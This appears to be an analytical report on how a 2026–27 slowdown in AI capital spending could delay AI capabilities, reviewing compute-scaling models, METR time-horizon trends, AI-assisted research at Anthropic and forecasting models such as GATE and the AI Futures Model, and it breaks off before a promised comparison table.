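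None of the four largest spenders has cut its plans because of the sell-off. Analysts expect their combined capex to rise from about $730 billion in 2026 to $935 billion in 2027, or 28%. That would be down from about 70% a year. But according to Goswami, analysts expected growth of only about 20% at the start of both 2024 and 2025, and it exceeded 50% both times. 聯合新聞網 reports that Alphabet alone expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, although its finance chief promised only a significant increase.

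Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft should publish their first detailed plans for 2027 in late January. Even those plans will be early evidence of how spending has responded, since they will come less than four months after Nvidia's shares peaked. After the Nasdaq peaked in 2000, technology spending held up for about two quarters, and most of the fall in telecoms capital spending came in the second year.

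## How slower compute growth delays AI capabilities

If the large cloud companies spend less in 2027 than forecasters expect, AI laboratories will have fewer chips and their models will probably improve more slowly. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give the most explicit estimate of this slowdown. They conclude that capability growth slows in proportion to compute growth, so if compute grows half as fast, capabilities do too.

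### METR's time horizon

Their measure of capability comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It gives the same tasks to an AI model and estimates how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% time horizon is shorter, because models are more reliable on shorter tasks.

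As METR (2026) explains, a time horizon describes how much human labour a model can replace. A time horizon of one week therefore does not mean that a model can work alone for a week. The model may need only a few hours to do work that would take a person a week.

From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute for research and development (R&D) grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025. R&D compute includes training runs and experiments but not serving customers. Many things in AI grew exponentially over those years, so the similar rates alone are weak evidence that compute growth drove the longer time horizons. The argument therefore depends on a model of how compute affects time horizons.

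### Why halving compute growth halves progress

The model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon Y depend only on effective compute, the product of training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

The other describes how laboratories improve their algorithms by running experiments, which use experimental compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which algorithms improve. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra experiments help, and β (beta) determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Economists use the same equation for research in general, usually with researchers as the input. Whitfill and colleagues use only compute as the input because they assume that a shortage of experiments limits progress more than a shortage of people.

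The derivation uses continuous growth rates, written g. Halving such a rate means that each doubling takes twice as long, so half of 3.3-fold annual growth is 1.8-fold. Effective compute grows at the rate of training compute plus the rate of algorithms. If 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ% (gamma, an elasticity), then

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

To find g_A, divide the equation for algorithms by A. Their growth rate is then proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, algorithms improve faster and faster, but this also makes A^β grow faster, until the two keep pace with each other. At that point λ × g_E = β × g_A, so

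g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this adjustment at a matter of months, because compute is growing so quickly. The last step assumes that a laboratory splits its R&D compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. Both then grow at the same rate g, and

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

If γ and λ/β stay constant, halving the exponential growth rate of compute (g) halves that of the time horizon (g_Y). The paper estimates γ at 0.454 and takes a value of 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI, which makes g_Y 0.89 times g. With compute growing 3.3-fold a year, the time horizon should double about every eight months, close to the seven months METR measured.

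The paper does not discuss level losses, but the same equations apply to them. After a level loss in compute, the time horizon eventually falls behind by the same length of time as compute, because the multiplier applies equally to the loss and to the growth that makes up for it. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a lasting 50% loss of R&D compute delays capabilities by seven months. About half of this delay appears in the first models trained after the loss. The rest builds up as fewer experiments slow algorithmic progress. The time horizon returns to its old path if compute does.

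When compute grows more slowly, so does the time horizon. If spending on compute stopped growing and chips kept becoming 30% more cost-effective a year, the time horizon would take about 32 months to double instead of seven.

### A test on two families of models

If γ is constant, plotting log time horizon against log training compute should give a straight line for models built with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, but ran METR's own tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does.

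The regression fits one slope to all 30 data points and lets each combination of family and benchmark have its own starting level. Training compute explains about 91% of the variation left after accounting for those starting levels (an R-squared of 0.906). The slope means that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The line flattened for the largest models. One reason may be that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which was too little for the largest model to make full use of its compute. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have produced an equally good model. This raised the R-squared to 0.949.

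They do not consider the result decisive, because it rests on two families and some curvature remains. More seriously, the test covers only the link from effective compute to time horizon. It provides no evidence that experimental compute limits the improvement of algorithms, which is the part other researchers dispute.

The framework also estimates that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year. This agrees with earlier work, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold, so the agreement is weak support for the model.

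### The forecast from OpenAI's 2025 spending plan

Whitfill and colleagues forecast time-horizon growth by multiplying projected compute growth by the past ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth. They used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate, and that compute growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–30 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that.

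| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | about 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | about 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | about 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them takes place after it begins. Suppose that time-horizon growth falls to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028 (an illustrative figure). A milestone that was due one year later would then take three years, arriving two years late. One that was due three and a half years later would arrive seven years late. The 80% time horizon reaches any given length later than the 50% one, so the slowdown delays it more.

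This forecast describes a planned slowdown, in which OpenAI expected to keep buying more compute and all its investors and suppliers meet their commitments. A crash would add a sudden loss to the slower growth. But OpenAI's plans have grown since the forecast. The report behind the projection had a $350 billion computing bill in its headline, and OpenAI has now agreed to buy $750 billion of computing by 2030. The two figures may not cover the same costs, but a forecast based on current plans would show shorter delays, provided that OpenAI can pay.

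### Researchers and diminishing returns

Including researchers in the equation for algorithmic progress changes the result only slightly. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues give research labour a weight of about two thirds and compute one third, and assume OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces time-horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% when researchers are left out. (With compute growing 3.3-fold a year, their inputs give a figure closer to 42%.) The reduction remains large because compute still contributes through both training and experiments, and had been growing much faster than staff.

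A funding shock would probably slow hiring too. If growth in staff and compute both halved, the reduction would be the full 50%. A chip shortage leaves money for salaries, so the 45% figure fits that case better.

The forecast is more sensitive to diminishing returns. A model in which γ falls as compute rises fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R-squared of 0.972. Under that assumption, the delay in reaching one-week tasks grows from two years to seven, because each step takes more compute than the one before and a laboratory has to make more of the progress after compute growth has slowed. If returns increased with scale instead, the delays in the table would be too long.

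### Faster progress since 2024

METR's measurements soon showed faster growth than the seven-month trend. By METR's estimate, time horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026, or a doubling every three and a half months. Part of the difference from earlier estimates comes from a change in the measure. METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks that month, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the scores of two older models, both versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's score by 55%.

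METR's next major update came in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing *The Information*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete about a working week of human work, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

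Compute growth does not appear to have risen to match. At the old ratio between compute growth and time-horizon growth, a doubling time of 3.6 months would require R&D compute to grow about tenfold a year, and one of 131 days would require about sevenfold. Training compute for leading language models grew fivefold a year and OpenAI's total compute grew fourfold, while its research share fell in 2025. At fourfold growth, the time horizon should have doubled every six months.

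Compute therefore seems to explain only a small part of the acceleration, although laboratories publish too little about their recent R&D compute to be sure. The strict proportionality that Whitfill and colleagues derived has fit the data poorly in its first year.

Epoch AI also finds faster progress on several measures and dates it to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models to work through problems step by step, largely by rewarding correct answers on practice tasks. The faster progress could reflect a one-off improvement in algorithms, after which progress would return to its old relation with compute. It could also reflect a rise in γ, meaning that capabilities now respond more strongly to compute and a compute slowdown would slow progress more than before. The fast trend has lasted about two years, which makes a one-off improvement somewhat less likely.

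Measurement error is probably too small to explain the change. METR (2026) acknowledges that its results depend more on analysis choices now that the best models complete most of its tasks. A correction in March cut recent time horizons by up to 20%, but 20% is only about five weeks of progress at the current pace.

A bigger doubt is whether the benchmarks reflect ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on real research tasks inside the company. The length of tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied. The comparison covers four months at one company, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's warning that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

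If the 3.6-month doubling continues, models will complete one-month tasks with 50% success by about mid-2027. That would be six years earlier than in the slowed forecast, and before the slowdown in that forecast begins. When progress is faster, models reach milestones while compute is still growing quickly, so a later shock delays them less.

An early shock would still delay AI capabilities. Suppose compute growth halved at the end of 2026 and the length of tasks AI can complete then doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6. AI would become able to complete one-month tasks about seven months later than without the shock, and one-year tasks about 20 months later.

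### Can AI researchers make up for missing compute?

The main objection to the proportional model is that AI systems are starting to do AI research. If they can keep improving algorithms without more chips, a compute shock will delay capabilities much less than the model predicts. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly assume away this possibility.

The best evidence for the objection comes from a METR study of Anthropic, described in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026). A METR team spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

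The blogger thezvi quotes the report's main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica notes that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. METR also studied a company whose compute was growing, so the absence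 of a bottleneck there is weak evidence about what would happen if the growth stopped.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that ideas are useful only if researchers can test them, and tests need chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but R&D compute also includes experiments. If AI made researchers several times more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them several times more compute. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

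L^0.55 × E^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and E now stands for all R&D compute. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of their joint effect. Applied to METR's 80%, that leaves 44% of the acceleration for AI.

Tadepalli infers the increase in compute from Anthropic's incentives, which is weaker evidence than observing it. If labour had grown fourfold and compute had only doubled, AI's share by the same method would be 57%. But under the formula, halving R&D compute would slow software progress by 27% however many researchers there were, so compute could matter even in a laboratory full of AI researchers.

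The formula assumes that extra labour can replace missing compute to a moderate degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At σ = 0, labour and compute work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, and extra labour without extra compute achieves nothing. Greenblatt's formula uses σ = 1. Above 1, each can largely replace the other. The table keeps his weights and shows how the speed of software progress changes with an illustrative tenfold increase in research labour.

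| Elasticity of substitution | Labour tenfold, compute unchanged | Labour tenfold, compute halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 0.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 1.05 times |
| 1 | 3.5 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 4.2 times |

At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in labour barely offsets the loss of half the compute, and no amount of labour could raise progress above 2.2 times its old speed without more chips. At σ = 2, losing half the compute hardly matters.

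Researchers don't know which row is right. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ from data on AI companies and gets opposite answers from two versions of its model. In the basic version, labour and compute are strong substitutes. In the version that accounts for the growing cost of experiments at the scale of the largest models, σ is close to zero. The paper describes its data on research compute and wages as limited. Which estimate is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or have to test ideas at full scale.

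*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists ways AI research could need less compute: better predictions from small experiments, software that makes experiments more compute-efficient, and research that needs few or no experiments. But it also notes that past software gains came while compute was growing quickly, and some may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves performance greatly at large scale but relatively little at small scale. A laboratory with no new compute might therefore find fewer such improvements than the historical record suggests.

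AI systems that do research also run on chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the research that AI supplies as the available compute multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it. A shock that halves a laboratory's compute would then halve both its AI workforce and its capacity for experiments, unless the laboratory took chips from elsewhere. The right-hand column of the table is optimistic because it assumes that the cut doesn't reduce the AI workforce.

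Anthropic's staff surveys allow a rough check. Employees using its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With compute unchanged, a 12-fold increase in labour would make software progress 3.9 times as fast at σ = 1 and twice as fast at σ = 0.5. METR's doubling refers to capabilities as a whole. If algorithms supplied a third of progress, as Epoch AI estimates for the decade to 2024, they would now have to improve about four times as fast to double the overall pace on their own.

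That fits σ = 1 surprisingly well, but the 12-fold figure comes partly from informal polls, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. If Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute, as Tadepalli suspects, a lower σ would fit the same numbers. The evidence so far favours some substitution over none, but it does not support a forecast that capabilities will keep accelerating through a long compute slump.

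### Moving chips from customers to research

An AI lab can protect its research from a shock for a while by shifting chips from serving customers to research. About half of OpenAI's compute went to research in 2025. Raising that share to 80% would give it about 60% more research compute without any new chips.

How long this lasts depends on how far growth has fallen. Let r be the research share at the start, m the highest share the laboratory can afford, G the baseline growth factor and h the lower growth factor of total compute after the shock. Research compute stays on its old path until

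t = ln(m/r) / ln(G/h)

The table uses a rise in the share from 50% to 80% and a baseline of 3.3-fold growth. The 80% is illustrative.

| Growth of total compute after the shock | Time for which research stays on its old path |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 1.7 years |
| 2-fold a year | 0.9 years |
| 1.5-fold a year | 0.6 years |
| None | 0.4 years |

A moderate slowdown in compute growth can therefore stay hidden for one to two years, but a complete stop shows within months. Once research's share of compute reaches its limit, research compute can grow only as fast as total compute. If total compute growth is twofold, research compute growth would drop from 3.3-fold to twofold about 11 months after the shock. Capabilities would slow somewhat later, since laboratories need time to train and release models, so time horizons measured in the first year would not show the slowdown.

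In the same case, the number of chips available to serve customers would fall by 23% over 11 months, instead of tripling as in the baseline. More efficient software could get more work out of those chips, but a laboratory in this position would struggle to increase its revenue.

The cause of the shock therefore affects how useful the reserve is. If customers have bought less than expected, as OpenAI's did in the autumn of 2026, some chips would be idle anyway, and moving them to research costs little revenue. If lenders withdraw or deliveries fail while demand is strong, the laboratory gives up income with each chip it moves to research, just when it needs cash. It might even have to move chips from research to serving customers, and research would then lose a larger share of its compute than the laboratory as a whole.

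A laboratory can also move research chips from experiments to its next big training run. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one of their checks that training uses a tenth of R&D compute. Doubling that share would reduce the compute for experiments by only 11%. Under the paper's estimates, the next model's time horizon would be 37% longer, which is about three months of progress at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. Later models would lose a little of that gain because algorithms would improve more slowly.

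By the same estimates, OpenAI should have moved those chips from experiments to training long ago, because the gain from a larger training run exceeds the loss from fewer experiments even in the long run. Either OpenAI was dividing its compute badly or, more likely, the model underestimates the value of experiments. If it does, taking chips from experiments to keep progress looking steady would slow progress in later years more than the model predicts.

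Outsiders rarely see how a laboratory divides its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measurements to track and includes a snapshot of the company's own figures. If other laboratories published theirs regularly, forecasters who saw the share of compute going to research rise while total compute grew more slowly would have months of warning before capabilities slowed.

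## Which assumptions dominate forecasts at each horizon

A forecast of AI for 2036 depends on dozens of assumptions, including the size of a shock in 2027. Forecasters use sensitivity analysis to find out which ones matter, changing a model's assumptions to see how far its output moves. For spending one year ahead, shocks and errors in today's figures matter most. Ten years ahead, the growth rate matters far more than either. In models that also forecast AI capabilities, how hard the remaining gains are and how much AI speeds up its own development often matter more than spending.

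### Testing a model's assumptions

The simplest way to test how much an assumption matters is to run the model with a low and a high value of that input while keeping the others at their central values. For example, spending that grows 1.7-fold a year is 202 times as large after ten years. At 1.4-fold growth it is 29 times as large, and at 2.1-fold growth it is 1,668 times as large. An error of 35% in the starting figure changes the result by only 35%, however long the forecast.

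This test can't show what happens when several inputs change together. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the forecaster draws every input at random from a range of plausible values, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how likely each outcome is, given those ranges.

The forecaster can then divide the variance of the results among the inputs. For an output Y and an input X, a common measure is

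S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

where E[Y | X] is the average result at a given value of X. If the inputs are independent and their effects simply add up, the shares sum to 100%. If some inputs matter only in combination, the shares sum to less.

All of these methods can mislead when inputs are correlated. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster is unsure about annual growth in both AI spending and chip performance per dollar, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for each, measured in natural logarithms. If the two are independent, the variance of growth in purchased compute is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If heavy buying drives up chip prices, so that the correlation is −0.5, the variance falls to 0.04. If better chips attract more money and the correlation is +0.5, it rises to 0.12.

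After ten years, the top of the 90% range is 105 times the median when the inputs are independent, 27 times with the negative correlation and almost 300 times with the positive one. A simulation that draws the inputs separately gives 105 even when they are correlated.

Correlation also makes it ambiguous how much of the variance to assign to each input. With a correlation of −0.5, each input on its own would produce a variance of 0.04, as much as both produce together, so a one-at-a-time test appears to assign 100% of the variance to each. The formula for S assigns 25% to each, and an even split assigns 50%. All three answers are valid because part of the variance comes from the relation between the inputs.

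The problem is serious for shocks because they tend to arrive together. In the autumn of 2026, share prices fell, credit tightened and OpenAI missed its revenue target within three months. If each event had a 10% chance in a given year, a simulation that treats them as independent would produce all three in one year out of a thousand. If they always occurred together, all three would happen in one year out of ten.

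### Why growth comes to dominate

The ranking of assumptions changes with the horizon because errors accumulate at different speeds. Let x be the logarithm of annual AI investment. After T years,

x(T) = x(0) + g × T + e(1) + e(2) + … + e(T)

Here x(0) is the starting value, g is the growth rate, and each e is that year's shock, which permanently raises or lowers the level. If all of these are independent, the variance is

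Var[x(T)] = σ₀² + σ_g² × T² + σ_e² × T

where the three sigmas are the standard deviations of the starting value, the growth rate and the yearly shocks. An error in the growth rate repeats every year in the same direction, so it produces a term in T². Independent shocks partly cancel, so their variance grows only in proportion to T. The error in the starting value stays the same.

The table uses illustrative standard deviations of 0.3 for the starting value, 0.2 for growth and 0.3 for each year's shock. If the central estimate of growth is 1.7-fold a year, a standard deviation of 0.2 means about a two-thirds chance that true growth lies between 1.4-fold and 2.1-fold.

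| Horizon | Share from starting value | Share from growth rate | Share from permanent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| 2 years | 21% | 37% | 42% |
| 5 years | 6% | 65% | 29% |
| 10 years | 2% | 80% | 18% |

Uncertainty about growth adds more variance to the forecast than shocks do once σ_g² × T² exceeds σ_e² × T. This happens after σ_e²/σ_g² years, or 2.25 years in this example. It happens later if the forecaster is more confident about growth, and with a standard deviation of 0.1 for growth, it takes nine years.

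If shocks are temporary, they matter even less in the long run. Suppose a share ρ of each shock survives from one year to the next. The shock term becomes

σ_e² × (1 − ρ^(2T)) / (1 − ρ²)

which levels off instead of growing. With ρ at 0.5, shocks account for 3% of the variance after ten years and growth for 95%. With ρ at 0.85, the value Yango assumed for the productivity of AI capital, they account for 7% and 91%. The one-year shares are the same as before, because a shock has had no time to fade.

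By contrast, shocks that change the growth rate itself matter more at longer horizons. Suppose g shifts permanently by a random amount each year, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A shift in the first of ten years affects all ten years of growth, a shift in the second year affects nine, and so on. Their total variance is 0.01 × (1² + 2² + … + 10²), or 3.85, which is almost as much as the 4.0 from not knowing the growth rate at the start and more than four times the 0.9 from permanent shocks to the level. After one year, these shifts contribute just 0.01, so a forecaster who judged them by their first-year effect would probably leave them out.

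The formula stops working when growth reaches a limit. The roughly $730 billion that the four largest spenders plan for 2026 would reach 5% of today's world output in under four years at 70% annual growth, and in about six years at 40%. If, for illustration, investors would provide at most 5%, both forecasts would give the same spending from the seventh year onwards. The growth rate would determine only when spending reached the ceiling, so the ceiling would be the important assumption for later years.

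### Models that take spending as given

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimates when developers will be able to afford to train an AI system that transforms the economy. She estimated the training compute required by using the human brain and its evolution as reference points, then projected chip prices, algorithmic progress and spending. Her median date was about 2050.

Cotra's model uses an investment path that she set in advance. Spending on the largest training run rises to a ceiling of about 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The path does not depend on revenue, interest rates or share prices, so anyone who wants to study a crash has to set a lower path by hand.

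A one-year shock is small compared with the uncertainty in the training requirement. Epoch AI later drew on Cotra's distribution for a range of 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP, with a central value of 10^36.5. That range spans eight orders of magnitude, while losing half of the compute is a change of 0.3 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would take eight years to grow from the bottom of the range to the top, and less than four months to make up the loss.

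Tom Davidson extended this approach in 2023 by modeling how AI could speed up its own development. His *Takeoff speeds report* estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020. He estimated that the second system would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first, according to Open Philanthropy, which published the report. The median time to cross this gap in his simulation is three years.

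Coefficient Giving, as the foundation is now called, explains that rising human investment and AI's own contribution to research both drive growth in that simulation. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap in three years requires growth of about 21-fold a year. At that rate, a lasting loss of half the effective compute delays the end of the transition by less than three months.

Davidson does not model firms' profit motives. Spending grows at rates he set, and grows faster after the "wake-up", when the value of AI has become obvious. In the model, a disappointing year for AI revenue therefore doesn't lower investment. He notes that strong demand could push chip prices back up, but says he has not analysed how large the effect might be. His model is better suited to studying a shock that delays the wake-up than one that hits lenders or chip factories.

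In *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI describes programming the model and running it 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. It also tested the importance of individual parameters, though it called this analysis superficial. The inputs that matter most include the compute needed for full automation and the gap between that requirement and the compute needed for 20% automation. If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap makes the transition longer but brings full automation forward, because less capable systems start helping with research earlier.

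Updating Davidson's model with later data was more informative than its sensitivity analysis. With its original settings, the model predicted AI that can do all cognitive tasks by around 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and entering the new figures moved the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Revising the growth inputs therefore shifted the date by about a decade, far more than any one-off loss of compute would.

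### GATE and the cost of building quickly

Investment in Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025) depends on what AI is expected to earn. In the model, compute lets AI automate tasks, automation raises output, and the extra output pays for more compute. Each year, a hypothetical planner divides world output among consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximise people's long-run well-being from consumption.

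The planner can't build compute arbitrarily fast, because the price of each unit rises with the speed of expansion. Let x be yearly purchases of compute as a share of the existing stock, a a timescale in years, and χ (chi) an exponent that determines how steeply costs rise. The cost of each unit, as a multiple of its normal price, is

((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

Epoch AI uses a = 2 years and an exponent of χ = 4 by default, and allows 1 to 4 years for a and 3 to 5 for χ. The default for a is based on data from 635 chip factories, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years to build depending on the region. The default for χ reflects a judgement that AI chips are harder to scale up than ordinary capital, for which Epoch AI assumes an exponent of 2. About 30% of the compute stock wears out each year, a rate based on failures in the Titan supercomputer.

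| Yearly purchases as a share of the stock | Cost multiple, lowest settings | Default | Highest settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (replacement only) | 1.3 | 2.3 | 8.4 |
| 100% | 2.3 | 10 | 156 |
| 200% | 4.3 | 39 | 1,476 |

These costs make a rapid catch-up after a shock very expensive, so the planner would spread the recovery over several years. Raising purchases from 100% to 200% of the stock multiplies spending by about eight at the default settings, 3.7 at the lowest and 19 at the highest. Where the true costs fall in this range is probably the most important question for anyone using GATE to study recoveries, and there is little evidence to settle it.

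Under the same formula, a spending cut reduces compute purchases by a smaller percentage. GATE starts with $200 billion of yearly spending on compute, which at its default prices buys the equivalent of 128% of the existing stock. Half the money would buy 100%, so a 50% cut in spending reduces purchases by 22%. (Epoch AI scaled its estimate of the starting stock down tenfold to count only what AI could use. Without that step, the reduction would be 29%.) In the stock equation used earlier, purchases fall by the same percentage as spending. GATE's result is more realistic if chip and memory prices fall quickly when buyers withdraw, but not if suppliers hold their prices and cut production.

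### Why GATE's planner invests $25 trillion at once

With default settings, GATE's planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) attributes this to the large potential payoff, since workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and AI that could do all their tasks would capture much of that.

A rough calculation shows why such a prize justifies haste. Suppose full automation is ten years away and would then be worth $50 trillion a year. At GATE's default discount rate of 5%, one year of that benefit is worth about $31 trillion today. Spending an extra $25 trillion now would pay off if it brought full automation forward by about ten months. (The ten years are illustrative.)

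The planner gains this time by spending very inefficiently. If the whole $25 trillion went on chips, it would be 125 times GATE's starting expenditure but, under the cost formula, would buy only four to six times as much compute in the first year.

Epoch AI's own writers doubt some of its GATE model's forecasts. *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, lists immediate investment of about 20% of world output among the unrealistic predictions. It attributes this partly to the assumption that software alone can replace workers in every task, when many tasks would also need robots. Potlogea and Ho consider the model's forecast of 23% world economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

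Potlogea and Ho tried to lower the investment their model predicts by adding obstacles. Assuming that developers capture only a small part of the benefits of their research hardly changed the first year's investment. Adding investor uncertainty, with a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, lowered it from 24% to about 15% of world output. That is still more than 20 times what the four largest spenders plan for 2026. They suggest several other reasons for the gap between predicted and planned spending, including expected taxes, regulation and investors' dislike of unfamiliar risks, but say they can't identify the main one. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

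A large part of the explanation is probably that the planner can redirect a quarter of world output without borrowing, whereas a real company has to persuade investors and may run out of cash before the returns arrive. GATE has no interest rates, share prices or wages, so it can't represent a credit crunch. Users can study a supply shock by raising the adjustment costs, and a restrictive policy by adding a tax or a cap on training runs.

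GATE is also poorly suited to modeling disappointing returns. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much automation each amount of compute will bring. In the version with uncertainty, the planner learns as AI improves, but the true path always ends in full automation, and each advance rules out only pessimistic possibilities. A forecaster interested in a bust would first have to change the assumption that full automation always arrives.

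Epoch AI has not published a full ranking of GATE's parameters. The technical paper says that the speed of automation depends mainly on the gap in compute between the start of substantial automation and full automation, much as in Davidson's model. This gap is about six orders of magnitude by default, and Epoch AI's range is from about four to nearly nine. If effective compute grew tenfold a year from early 2025, substantial automation would begin after about five years at the default, or after two to six and a half years across the range. An early start would give companies revenue to invest long before full automation, so they would depend less on outside money.

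Other assumptions had less effect than Potlogea and Ho expected. Making tasks much harder to substitute for one another usually didn't prevent a large acceleration in growth. When the model included research spillovers, investor uncertainty and workers who can't change jobs, its world economy still grew 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks.

Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions. It warns that the software sometimes fails to find the best plan, and suggests changing parameters slightly to see whether a strange result persists. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* lists matching the model to real data as work still to be done. GATE is therefore more useful for understanding how costs and expectations affect investment than for predicting how much companies will spend.

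### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, released a forecasting model called the AI Futures Model at the end of December 2025. It starts from METR's time horizons instead of comparisons with the brain. Its main early milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. The model then estimates how quickly AI acquires research judgement, such as choosing which experiments to run, and how quickly it then improves itself.

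The model takes projections of compute and human staff as inputs, with growth that slows in later years. These projections do not respond to revenue or to the model's own results, so a user has to represent a funding shock by lowering them. The shock then affects researchers' experiments as well as the size of training runs, because the model counts the compute needed for both.

With one developer's central settings, the new model reaches its coding milestone about five years later than the AI 2027 model did. The developers attribute about two of those years to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. They attribute about one year each to slower projected growth in compute and staff, to counting compute for experiments, and to revised estimates of other parameters, mostly about time horizons. Roughly two of the five years therefore involve compute,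 though making the changes in a different order could have given a different split.

The shape of the time-horizon trend matters at least as much. With another developer's settings, the forecast date for an automated coder is 2029 if each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. If the doublings keep a constant pace, the date moves to 2034, or to 2030 if that pace is one doubling about every four months, as seen since 2024.

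The 2026 updates have been small compared with these differences. In January, the developers corrected an error in their comparison with AI 2027, which moved the coding milestone slightly later. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the recent doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The 3.6 months reported in November is shorter still and supports the early end of the range. But the faster pace may have come from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind reasoning models. One of the developers expected that boost to fade once this training used most of the available compute.

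Forecasts for the period after AI can do all AI research depend mostly on how long each doubling in research speed takes relative to the one before, when only the AI's research judgement improves. In the central case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get shorter. If the first doubling took three months, ten doublings would take about six and a half years if each were 20% longer than the last, and only ten months if each were 30% shorter. The full model also includes growing compute, which shortens the slower case. A compute shock would matter a great deal in the slower case but very little in the faster one.

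### Putting the assumptions on one scale

The models measure different things, so a simple calculation is needed to compare their main assumptions on a common scale. It starts from GATE's estimate of 5×10^25 effective FLOP in early 2025 and uses GATE's central requirement of 10^36.5 for full automation. The other inputs are illustrative. Each year, training compute grows fivefold and algorithmic efficiency doubles. In the right-hand column, spending reaches a ceiling after four years, and compute then grows only 1.3-fold a year as chips improve.

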